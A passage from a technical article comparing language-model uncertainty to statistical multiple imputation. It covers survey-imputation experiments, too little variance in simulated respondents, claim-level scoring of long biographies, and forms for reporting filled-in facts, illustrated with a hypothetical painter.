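| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045, 0.181, 76% | 0.064, 0.183, 65% | 0.049, 0.186, 78% |
| Qwen3-30B, 100 examples | 0.036, 0.205, 84% | 0.061, 0.202, 78% | 0.050, 0.218, 85% |
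| Qwen3-30B, no examples | 0.064, 0.183, 64% | 0.081, 0.189, 60% | 0.065, 0.196, 68% |

With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b estimates the slope about as well as MICE does. Its intervals are 16 to 27% narrower than MICE's but contain the true slope less often, and the difference in coverage is statistically significant when the gaps depend on ideology. Discarding respondents with incomplete data gives slightly better coverage than the language model. Without examples, the models rely only on their training and the respondent's characteristics, and their intervals miss the true slope far too often.

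The language models' coverage also depends on the subject of the survey. Across the 14 Pew surveys, coverage is at least 86% for MICE but falls as low as 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B, with the worst results on race and on gender and leadership. On both German election surveys, gpt-oss-120b reaches only 78%. A user would therefore need to test a model on similar questions before trusting its intervals. Imputing one question took about 15 minutes on data-centre chips with gpt-oss-120b and 1 to 7 seconds on ordinary computers with the statistical methods. The study used only models that researchers can run themselves, since survey data are often confidential. Stronger commercial models might do better.

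Accuracy was also a poor predictor of valid intervals. A version of MICE based on decision trees best predicted individual answers in two of the three columns, but its coverage was only 73 to 85%. When the gaps depended on the answer itself, the models given no examples best matched the overall distribution of hidden answers but had some of the lowest coverage.

### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

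Holtdirk and colleagues expected the intervals to be too narrow because repeated draws from one language model are not proper imputation. They tested this by repeating the whole procedure 100 times for two questions, using Qwen3-30B.

The first question is how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive job. With gaps completely at random and 100 examples, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across repetitions, so a 95% interval should be about 0.20 wide (3.92 standard deviations). The actual intervals averaged 0.198, but coverage was only 19%, because the estimates were 0.14 too low on average and an interval of this width extends only 0.10 to either side.

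The second question asks how often people see misleading altered videos. The estimates were 0.05 too low on average, but their standard deviation was only about 0.03. An interval 0.12 wide would have been enough for that variation, and the actual interval was 0.21 wide, so coverage was 96% despite the bias. The variation is probably small partly because the model fills half of every sample from the same general beliefs, which change less between samples than real people's answers do.

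In this check, the intervals missed the truth because of bias, not because they were too narrow, but the two faults are hard to separate. A proper method would redraw the relation between ideology and views on ambitious women for each completed copy. Qwen3-30B used much the same mistaken relation every time, so its error never appeared as disagreement between copies, and it looks like bias across 100 repetitions with the same model. A researcher could test this by using an ensemble of models and checking whether the intervals widen enough to contain the truth.

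How a program draws from a distribution also affects bias. Holtdirk and colleagues tried several temperatures for TabPFN's predicted probabilities on ten Pew questions that they used to choose settings.

| How the program picks an answer | Median error | Median interval width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 0.101 | 0.184 | 42% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.199 | 78% |
| Temperature 0.75 | 0.043 | 0.211 | 88% |
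| Temperature 1 | 0.049 | 0.214 | 90% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.071 | 0.209 | 66% |

The interval widens by only 16% between the first row and temperature 1, while the error halves. Always picking the most likely answer distorts the relation between the variables, as regression imputation does. A temperature of 1.5 adds noise unrelated to ideology, which presumably weakens the relation. Temperature 1 has the best coverage. These results are evidence against imputing at a temperature of 0.1, as both table-cell studies did, when the goal is to estimate relations between variables.

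### Simulated respondents vary too little

Researchers have also used language models to answer whole surveys in place of people. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and found that its answers reproduced many patterns in human opinion. But Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 exaggerated the hostility between political and racial groups about sevenfold, according to the hurricane study by Wang and colleagues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes too little variance in simulated answers as a consistent finding in the field.

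Newer models still show the problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each prompt gave a profile of one person, with their country, nine other facts such as age and health, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions as each person, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part that a regression can predict from the profile and the remainder, scaled so that the human answers have a total variance of 1.

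| Source of answers | Predictable from profile | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Gemini's total variance is fairly close to the human total, so checking only overall variance would miss most of the problem. People with the same profile differ a great deal, but the models mostly give the answer typical of that profile, as regression imputation does. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with the estimated average for a profile (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did (0.44), but only weakly with the answer of the person they were based on (0.28 and 0.26).

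Asking again doesn't restore the missing differences. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for 1,000 of the profiles. The variance between repetitions was only 12% of the human remainder, which is the variance that an imputer's random noise should have. In the example of the 100 measurements, draws with 12% of the right variance would give nominal 95% intervals a coverage of about 85%, hardly better than the 83% from filling every gap with the mean. For this way of drawing, then, the intervals really would be too narrow. (GPT-5-mini doesn't let users set the temperature, and Gemini ran at temperature 0, so the study doesn't show what a higher temperature would do.)

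The size of the shortfall varies between studies. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model trained to imitate participants in social-science experiments had a median standard deviation 0.49 times the human one, and for 28 outcomes it gave the same answer for every participant. More information about each person can reduce the shortfall. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents based on a person's actual survey answers varied more on all four scales tested than those based on demographics alone.

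### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

Holtdirk and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking for probabilities. They tried 84 combinations of prompts and ways of choosing examples. With Qwen3-30B, the form of the prompt mattered most, and prompts that asked for a distribution gave some of the lowest errors. The advantage was smaller with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using 59 questions about economic opinions from a Pew survey, for the general public and six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. In one test, the models answered as individual members of the group, and a program counted the answers. In the other, the models stated the group's distribution. The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. For example, if 70% of people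 agree and the model's figure is 50%, the error is 0.20.

| Model | Error of sampled answers | Error of stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters, base | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion, post-trained | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion, base | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion, post-trained | 0.43 | 0.19 |
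| Claude Opus 4.6, post-trained | not tested | 0.14 |

Sampling answers from the post-trained models is less accurate than assuming that all four options are equally popular, which gives an error of 0.27 and requires no knowledge of public opinion. The sampled answers were too similar even at temperature 1.5. The same models are much more accurate when they state the distribution, so they have information about the spread of opinion that their sampled answers don't reflect. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models answered in free text in the first test and saw the options only in the second. But a version of the first test that used the probabilities of the answer options supported the main findings.

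Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model one dominant character, a helpful assistant, and that its imitations of other people are all filtered through that character. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes the output less random. Either would explain why a stated distribution degrades less. It is a single answer to a factual question about a population, and a model can report that 30% of people disagree without disagreeing in 30% of its answers.

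Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites work by Meister and colleagues in which stated distributions were more accurate than both token probabilities and a long list of sampled answers written in one output. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), stated distributions also tended to be more accurate, except for models trained on human behaviour. One of those, Centaur-70B, ranked second with sampled answers and last with stated distributions.

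Drawing from a stated distribution also works with models that don't let users set the temperature, because the researcher's own program supplies the randomness. The researcher can inspect the imputation model before drawing from it. But draws from a single stated distribution don't reflect uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

It is less clear that the method would help with a painter's birth year. Training text contains a lot about how opinions are distributed, including published polls, but no poll reports how to spread probability over one painter's possible birth years.

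## Where does the analogy fail for open-ended text?

In the survey experiments, the researchers knew which answers were missing and which slope they would calculate from the completed data. A museum that asks a language model for a painter's biography knows neither, because the model selects which facts to include and nobody has specified what to calculate from the text.

### A text has no empty cells

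In a data table, empty cells show which values are missing before anyone fills them, but a request for a short biography has no such cells. The model may or may not include a teacher or a place of death. If only one of three sampled biographies names a teacher, the museum has no other name to compare it with.

The museum could create the cells itself by giving the model a form with entries for birth year, birthplace and teacher, and having the model complete it several times. This is the best solution when somebody can list the facts in advance, but it misses any fact that nobody thought to ask for.

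A program can create the cells afterwards by splitting the finished text into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that split an answer into sentences or single claims, score each one by comparing it with other sampled answers, and combine the scores. A language model extracts the claims, seemingly reliably. When the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand, they found one that distorted the original and 13 that made no sense without their context. They also found three omissions.

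Splitting a text doesn't reveal which claims the model filled in, so the program has to score all of them.

### Nothing defines the pooled answer

Rubin's rules average a quantity that the analyst has chosen. A set of sampled biographies can't be averaged, and a vote among them fails because two long texts rarely contain exactly the same facts. If ten biographies all differ in meaning, their discrete semantic entropy is log 10, whether they disagree about one detail or everything. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most uncertainty measures for short answers do not apply directly to the claims in a long answer.

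The usual fix is to treat the truth of each claim as a separate estimand. The share of samples that support a claim is then a pooled estimate, much like a vote share. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests on biographies, the average claim score correlated with the share of correct claims at 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. A score based on the semantic entropy of whole biographies correlated at only 0.31 to 0.47.

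A program can also use claim scores to produce a single text, by dropping low-scoring claims and having a language model rewrite the biography from the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, dropping the lower-scoring half raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. Out of 100 claims, that removes about 23 of the 28 wrong ones, but also 27 of the 72 correct ones. The reader still gets one text with no visible spread, as in single imputation, though with fewer errors.

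*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains the model to output a confidence for each claim, so a program can filter claims without comparing samples.

### When the other samples leave a claim out

Suppose the museum samples three biographies of its painter:

- The painter was born in Siena in 1460, trained with a goldsmith, won the altarpiece commission in 1480 and died in Florence.
- The painter was born in Siena in 1455, won the altarpiece commission in 1480 and died in Florence.
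- The painter was born in Pisa and won the altarpiece commission in 1480.

The museum wants to use the first biography, so it checks each claim against the other two. Each of those two biographies can support the claim, contradict it or omit it. The last three columns show the claim's score if the museum counts an omission against the claim, ignores it, or counts it in the claim's favour.

| Claim | Support | Contradiction | Silence | Against | Ignored | In favour |
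|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Siena | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Born in 1460 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trained with a goldsmith | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Won the commission in 1480 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Died in Florence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The goldsmith has the lowest possible score in one column and the highest in another, although no other biography covers the painter's training.

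Bouchard and colleagues tested all three treatments. A small language model estimated the probability p₊ that a sample supports a claim and the probability p₋ that it contradicts it. The three scores average p₊, p₊/(p₊ + p₋) and 1 − p₋ over the samples. In practice, silent samples still affect the second score, which is meant to ignore them. A silent sample with a p₊ of 0.02 and a p₋ of 0.01 contributes 0.67, and one with the two values reversed contributes 0.33.

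The test covered biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta each wrote one answer to check and ten more samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia, and GPT-4o agreed with about 90% of the grades in a subset. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Score for each claim | Biographies | Science and geography |
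|---|---|---|
| Silence counts against the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Ratio of support to support plus contradiction | 0.68–0.79 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Silence counts in the claim's favour | 0.63–0.73 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Graph of claims and samples, best version | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Separate question about each claim, best version | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

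Of the three treatments, counting silence against a claim worked best for every model on both sets. Models probably repeat facts they have learned well more often than details they invent. This treatment still gives low scores to true facts that are too minor to appear in most samples. The test may understate this problem because the science and geography topics were those with the longest Wikipedia articles. The scores are also better for ranking claims than as probabilities. On biographies, the average gap between score and accuracy was 0.10 to 0.15 when silence counted against a claim, and up to 0.61 when it counted in favour.

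The graph methods collect the claims from all the samples, link each claim to every sample that supports it, and give central claims high scores. *SeSE* (2025) uses a similar graph and assigns more uncertainty to claims in sparsely connected parts. In Bouchard and colleagues' test, the graphs improved little on counting the samples that support each claim, although with ten samples the graphs need 31 additional model outputs per answer and counting needs 11. Counting worked nearly as well with five samples as with ten.

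One way to deal with silence is to ask the model about the missing fact. *IUQ* (2026) turns each claim into questions for the model, so the museum would ask directly who the painter trained with. Bouchard and colleagues' version of this idea had the lowest AUROCs in most of their tests. It also requires many more outputs. An answer with 25 claims, one question per claim and six answers per question needs 176 additional outputs.

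### How much detail makes two answers different?

The results are poor partly because a single claim often makes a bad question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If a program asks for Ryan's profession, the model can correctly answer comedian, writer or presenter, and the variation looks like uncertainty. If it asks whether Ryan was an actor, the question contains the answer. The original sentence listed all of Ryan's professions, and a question that asks for the full list has one correct answer. On biographies, questions made from whole sentences gave AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69, slightly better than questions made from claims.

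Sentences have a different drawback, because one wrong detail makes the whole sentence wrong. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. Comparing claims with the other samples also detected errors better than comparing sentences did. Farquhar and colleagues had used units of intermediate size, each containing several claims, and got better results with the question method. Li and colleagues labelled only whole answers in OpenHalDet because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries and code.

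Even the spread of a single fact depends on the level of detail. The model's distribution for the painter's birth year, from 1440 to 1460, has an entropy of 1.57. Grouping the same probabilities by decade lowers the entropy to 1.09, and grouping them by century lowers it to 0. A curator who needs only the century therefore has no uncertainty, provided the model is well calibrated. Someone who knows the purpose has to choose the level of detail before a program counts the groups.

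### Several answers can be right

When a question has only one right answer, a wide spread does indicate ignorance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this and show why it fails when several answers are right. If p\* is the true distribution over answers and p is the model's, the total uncertainty is

−Σ p\*ₖ log pₖ = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

The entropy H(p\*) is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part,

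KL(p\*‖p) = Σ p\*ₖ log(p\*ₖ/pₖ),

measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

For the painter's birthplace, the model gives Siena 0.60, Pisa 0.30 and Lucca 0.10. The aleatoric part is 0, and the epistemic part is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If one of the three towns is right, this is at least −log 0.60, or 0.51. If the question asks for any town in Tuscany and the true distribution matches the model's, the epistemic part is 0.

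No formula that uses only the model's distribution can tell these cases apart. For any distribution over K answers, the truth might match it exactly, or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under the model. That probability is at most 1/K, so in that case the epistemic part would be at least log K.

Models in an ensemble can also disagree when none of them is wrong. If three models are asked to name one component of the fire triangle, and the first always answers heat, the second fuel and the third oxygen, their answers all differ but are all correct.

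Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions from how often facts occur together in text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. On questions of this kind, existing uncertainty measures were little better than chance at identifying epistemic uncertainty. But under their demanding definition, a model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.89, even though it is never wrong. That uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who wants just one correct name.

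### Showing the model its earlier answers

Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, use *iterative prompting* to try to distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that is choosing among several valid answers. They ask a question, add the model's answer to the prompt as one possible answer, and ask again. The added answer should not affect the next one if several answers are valid, but a model that is unsure of a fact may copy whatever answer the prompt contains.

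They first showed the effect by repeating an answer many times in the prompt. After the prompt repeated 100 times that Paris was an answer to the question about the UK's capital, the model still gave London a probability of about 96%, counting only those two cities. For Ireland's national instrument, the model initially gave the correct answer, the harp, a probability of 0.94, against 0.06 for the uilleann pipes. Repeating the wrong answer soon brought the harp's probability close to 0. When the question asked for any city in the UK, repeating Manchester left London with a substantial probability.

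The score is the *mutual information* of successive answers. If q(y₁, y₂) is the probability of a pair of answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the first and second answers separately, it is

I = Σ q(y₁, y₂) log [q(y₁, y₂) / (q₁(y₁) q₂(y₂))].

Suppose a model is asked twice to name an alcoholic drink. Each answer is wine or beer with equal probability, and the second doesn't depend on the first. When the model is asked twice for the painter's birth year, each answer is 1460 or 1440 with equal probability, but the second repeats the first 90% of the time. The entropy of a single answer is 0.69 in both cases, while the mutual information between the two answers is 0 for the drink and 0.37 for the birth year. As with the coin that always lands on the same unknown side, the difference shows up only when successive draws are compared.

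The score is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty, measured here as the distance from the model's distribution q to the true one p. If successive answers are independent under p,

KL(q‖p) = I + KL(q₁‖p₁) + KL(q₂‖p₂),

and the last two terms cannot be negative. They can be large when I is 0, however. A model that answers 1460 regardless of the prompt has a score of 0 even if the painter was born in 1445. A high score therefore indicates ignorance, but a low score does not establish knowledge.

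In tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro, mutual information and semantic entropy performed about equally well on TriviaQA and AmbigQA, where most questions have one answer. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of questions that asked for a type of some object, selected because the model's answers varied widely. With a threshold set for the mixture, the system abstained on almost all the questions with varied answers when it used semantic entropy. When it used mutual information, it answered many more of them and made few mistakes. The comparison somewhat favours mutual information, because the model answered all the added questions correctly. It shows that mutual information tolerates harmless variation, but not that it can detect wrong answers to questions with many right ones.

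The method does not extend to a whole biography. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues point out that answers are not independent when they are parts of a story, since the second part should depend on the first. The museum could still apply the method to a single question from the biography, such as the painter's birth year.

### Questions with more than one reading

Answers can also vary because the question is unclear. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) introduces 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It tests 16 uncertainty measures, though not the mutual-information score, on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each measure is scored on how efficiently rejecting the most uncertain answers removes errors, where 1 is the best possible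 and 0 is no better than random rejection.

Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. When the researchers mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones, it scored 0.44. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42 respectively. All 16 measures did worse in both of the harder settings, but for opposite reasons. Several valid answers make the samples vary when nothing is wrong, whereas a vague question often makes them agree because the model settles on one reading. The models almost never asked for clarification. (The grading counted any direct answer to a vague question as wrong, even if it was right under a reasonable reading, which accounts for part of the second drop.)

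Earlier results fit this pattern. *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty measures lost less accuracy on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions than on questions that clearly have several answers. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues also found low entropy on most AmbigQA questions with more than one answer.

Many researchers class ambiguity as aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, while a user can remove ambiguity by explaining the question. They measure it by how much clarification would reduce the entropy of the answer. If Y is the answer, x the question and c a possible clarification, this is

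H(Y | x) − Σ P(c | x) H(Y | x, c).

Suppose two painters have the same name, one born in 1460 and the other in 1490, and the model gives each year half the time. The entropy of its answers is 0.69 nats without clarification and 0 once the user has named the painter's town, so all of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity. But a model that always interprets the name as the more famous painter's gives 1490 every time, so its answers don't reveal the ambiguity.

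*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore recommends measuring ambiguity from the plausible readings of a question, without generating any answers. A list of readings that included both painters would reveal the ambiguity even if every sampled answer were 1490. The system could then ask which painter the user means. Knowing that a question is ambiguous also helps in interpreting the remaining spread. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this information improves error prediction, but its models had to be trained on questions already labeled for ambiguity.

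### Claims that depend on one another

Scoring each claim separately loses the relations between claims. Suppose the museum has no contract for another painter, and three sampled biographies of that painter give the following details.

| Biography | Birth year | First commission | Age at first commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1460 | 1480 | 20 |
| Second | 1460 | 1485 | 25 |
| Third | 1455 | 1480 | 25 |

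Each of the three biographies is internally consistent. Two give 1460 as the birth year, two give 1480 as the year of the first commission, and two give 25 as the painter's age at the time. A program that keeps every claim with majority support would write that the painter was born in 1460 and won a first commission in 1480 at the age of 25, but someone born in 1460 would have been at most 20 in 1480.

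Scoring each claim separately also gives the wrong probability for a combination of claims. Suppose six of ten biographies describe a prodigy born in 1460, and the other four describe an ordinary painter born in 1440. The birth year 1460 and the word "prodigy" each have a score of 0.6. Multiplying the scores gives 0.36, but the two claims occur together in 60% of the biographies.

The same thing can happen in a data table. *Multiple Imputation* (Murray, 2018) explains that if the imputer leaves out a variable that the analyst later uses, the imputed values are wrongly independent of it. Suppose painters who trained in a family workshop were on average four years younger than other painters when they won their first commission. Half of the ages in each group are missing at random, and the museum fills them in without using training. The imputed ages have the same average in both groups, so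 the difference shrinks to about two years, and creating more completed copies does not restore the other two.

The solution is to keep each biography whole, calculate the quantity of interest in each one, and then pool the results, as the museum did with the first painter's age. Separate questions are still useful for finding doubtful claims. The model tends to become less uncertain after a first fabrication, so asking for the painter's age without including the invented birth year may restore the uncertainty.

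### Imputing for an unknown use

The problem with the workshop-trained painters is a lack of *congeniality*, a term that Meng introduced in 1994 for the fit between an imputer's model and an analyst's. In Murray's account, the two are congenial if a single Bayesian model can meet two conditions:

- With complete data, its estimate and variance match those of the analyst's method.
- With incomplete data, its distribution for the missing values matches the imputer's.

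The imputer's model and the analyst's model seldom match exactly, especially when different people build them. Xie and Meng showed in 2017 that if the imputer's model is more general than the analyst's, the usual intervals generally remain valid, although they may be wider than necessary. This result requires, among other things, that ignoring relevant data would not improve the analyst's method. If the imputer's model is more restrictive, as when the museum ignores training, the intervals may cover the truth too rarely. Meng advised making imputation models "as general and objective as practical".

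Xie and Meng also proposed a more cautious variance for a single quantity,

T = (√U + √B)² + B/m.

With very many copies, this gives 2.74 instead of 1.43 in the 100-measurement example, so the interval is 38% wider. The formula assumes that the imputer's model is general enough to include the truth. It widens the interval but does not move the estimate, so it would not restore the two years that disappeared from the comparison of painters.

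A language model's draws also depend on the prompt, so having learned from text on almost every subject does not by itself make the model general enough. If the museum gives only names and towns when it asks for 100 biographies, the model cannot relate a painter's age to records of the painter's training that it has never seen. Holtdirk and colleagues could avoid this in their survey experiment because they knew the analysis in advance and included each respondent's ideology in the prompt.

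Writers of ordinary text seldom know how others will use it. The museum may want biographies for wall labels, and a historian may later use them to compare workshops. *Why and when multiple imputation works* distinguishes imputations by scope. A broad scope suits public data that many people will analyse in different ways, an intermediate scope covers the related analyses of one project, and a narrow scope covers a single analysis. A published biography may need a broad scope even if its author wrote the prompt for one purpose.

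If the museum knows the historian's question in advance, it can put the training records in the prompt and sample complete biographies for that comparison. Otherwise, it can keep several complete biographies of each painter, together with the prompts, instead of one polished version. According to the textbook, the imputer is responsible for stating the scope of the imputations, so the museum should also record that the model did not see the training records. The historian would then know not to use the filled-in ages to compare workshops.

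## How can an answer show what was filled in?

A museum that keeps several complete biographies, with a note of what the model had not seen, is much like a statistical agency that publishes incomplete survey data. The US Census Bureau's public files for the American Community Survey have a flag beside each item that shows whether the Bureau filled it in. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances publishes five completed records for each household, so users can apply Rubin's rules. A shadow variable beside each value records how it came about, such as whether the household named an exact amount, gave only a range or did not know. Users also get a codebook, and sample weights for calculating the within variance.

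Such files show that somebody filled in a value, how widely the alternatives vary, and what the imputer based them on. A reader who knows only that 1460 is a guess can't tell whether the other plausible dates span two years or fifty. Even if the guess comes with a probability of 30%, the reader can't tell whether the figure rests on a record of the painter's apprenticeship or on what biographies of painters usually say.

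### What a flag cannot repair

Some analysts have relied on flags alone. *Ad-hoc solutions* describes the *indicator method*, in which the analyst replaces every missing value of a predictor with zero and adds a second predictor, the indicator, which marks the records where the value was missing. The regression then uses every record.

Suppose a historian has the fees, ages and numbers of assistants of many painters. The fee rises by 10 florins for each standard deviation of age and doesn't depend on the number of assistants. Older painters tend to have more assistants, however, and the correlation is 0.5. Half of the ages are missing completely at random. With the indicator method, the historian finds an effect of 8.6 florins for age and 2.9 for assistants, and adding more painters doesn't help. If β is the true effect of age, r the correlation and p the share of ages observed, the false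 effect of assistants is

βr(1 − p)/(1 − pr²).

Every flag in this data set is accurate. The error arises because, for painters without a recorded age, the number of assistants is the only clue to age, so the regression attributes part of age's effect on the fee to the number of assistants. The indicator can't correct this because it can only shift the predicted fee of all these painters by the same amount. Dropping these painters would give the correct slopes here, and so would multiple imputation with a suitable model.

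The false effect disappears when r is 0, which is why the method can work in a randomised trial. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treatment is unrelated on average to anything measured beforehand. According to *Ad-hoc solutions*, the estimated treatment effect is unbiased if values are missing only from the earlier measurement, all patients follow their assigned treatment, and the model is linear without interactions. In observational data, the method can cause severe bias even when few values are missing.

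### One passage in six forms

A flag on the painter's birth year likewise warns the historian but provides nothing to calculate with. A language model's answer can include more than a flag. The table shows six ways to rewrite the museum's original report, which gives the birth year as 1460, using the model's own distribution for the year.

| Form | Passage |
|---|---|
| Blank | The painter's birth year is unknown. The first large commission came in 1480. |
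| Less specific statement | The painter was born between 1440 and 1460 and won a first large commission in 1480, at an age between 20 and 40. |
| Weighted alternatives | The painter was born in 1460 (30%), 1455 (20%), 1450 (20%), 1445 (15%) or 1440 (15%) and won a first large commission in 1480, at the corresponding age of 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40. |
| Confidence on each claim | The painter was born in 1460 (30%) and won a first large commission in 1480 (99%), at the age of 20 (30%). |
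| Source labels | The painter was born in 1460 (recalled, no document) and won a first large commission in 1480 (retrieved from the contract), at the age of 20 (inferred from the two years). |
| Complete drafts | Draft 1: Born in 1460, the painter won a first large commission in 1480, at only 20, and must have been a prodigy. Draft 2: Born in 1445, the painter won a first large commission in 1480, at 35, after years of smaller work. Draft 3: Born in 1455, the painter won a first large commission in 1480, at 25. |

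### Blanks and broader statements

A model penalized for wrong answers during training can learn to leave blanks, or a program can delete every claim whose score falls below a threshold. The reader then learns only that the score was too low, so a year with a probability of 30% looks the same as one with a probability of 1%.

Blanks also remove correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is right on 75% of questions. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, the model must give up 52% of its correct answers. Calibration doesn't prevent this. If the model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, a threshold can only keep all of them or remove all of them, including the 60 correct ones. The simulated confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.71, typical of published results. At an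 AUROC of 0.85, the model still loses about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or more.

For later analysis, however, a blank is better than an unmarked guess. A historian with workshop records can see the gap and impute the year from evidence the language model didn't have.

A less specific statement keeps more of the information. Of the ten sampled birth years for the sculptor, eight were 1931 or 1933, so 80% of the samples support "in the early 1930s". A program can search for the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of the probability. For the painter, 1450 to 1460 contains 70% of the model's probability and 1440 to 1460 contains all of it. The range shows how far apart the alternatives are but not which are more likely.

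This form adds almost no work for readers, since a range is as easy to read as a year, but it hides the guess. Readers can't tell whether "born in the mid-fifteenth century" is a guess or comes from a tax record. The form also needs a useful broader category. If the samples are Siena, Pisa and Lucca, the answer can be "Tuscany". But if the painter's teacher is a goldsmith in one sample, a bishop in another and an uncle in a third, no useful category covers all three.

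### Listing the alternatives

Weighted alternatives preserve most of what repeated sampling reveals about a single fact. The simplest way to produce them is to draw the samples and have a model summarise them. Asking the model directly for all the possible answers would take less compute, but it works only if the model can describe its own distribution over answers.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, devised a measure called SelfReflect to test this. A perfect summary S of the sampled answers A would predict the next sampled answer B exactly as well as the samples themselves do:

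P(B | S) = P(B | A).

Statisticians call such a summary *sufficient*. To test whether a summary is sufficient, a program takes a newly sampled answer, hides one word and has a second language model predict that word twice, once from the summary and once from 50 samples. The score is the average distance between the two predictions, so a lower score is better. For the painter, the list of five weighted years would predict a hidden birth year about as well as 50 biographies would, but "born in 1460" would predict 1460 far too often.

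The table shows average scores on three sets of questions, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Greedy answer alone | Asked for all possibilities | Asked to reason about possibilities first | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

For these models, asking for all possibilities gave a worse picture of the distribution than stating the greedy answer. On 46% of questions, the Qwen model's samples contained several different answers, and the greedy answer gave only one of them. On 36%, the samples agreed, but the reasoned summary still offered alternatives. Models trained to reason did no better. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 93 for the greedy answer, 96 when asked for all possibilities and 86 when it summarised ten samples.

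The differences look small, but there may be little room for improvement. On one subset, people who summarised Qwen2.5's samples by hand scored 90, and the model's own summaries of its samples scored 88. Summarising ten samples took 3.7 seconds instead of 1.6 and produced 175 characters instead of 105. In return, 76% of the summaries on one set of questions contained the true answer, compared with 71% of the greedy answers. (Naming more possibilities makes this easier.)

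Training can teach a model to list alternatives without separate samples. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then give K different answers, each with a confidence qᵢ. If cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)².

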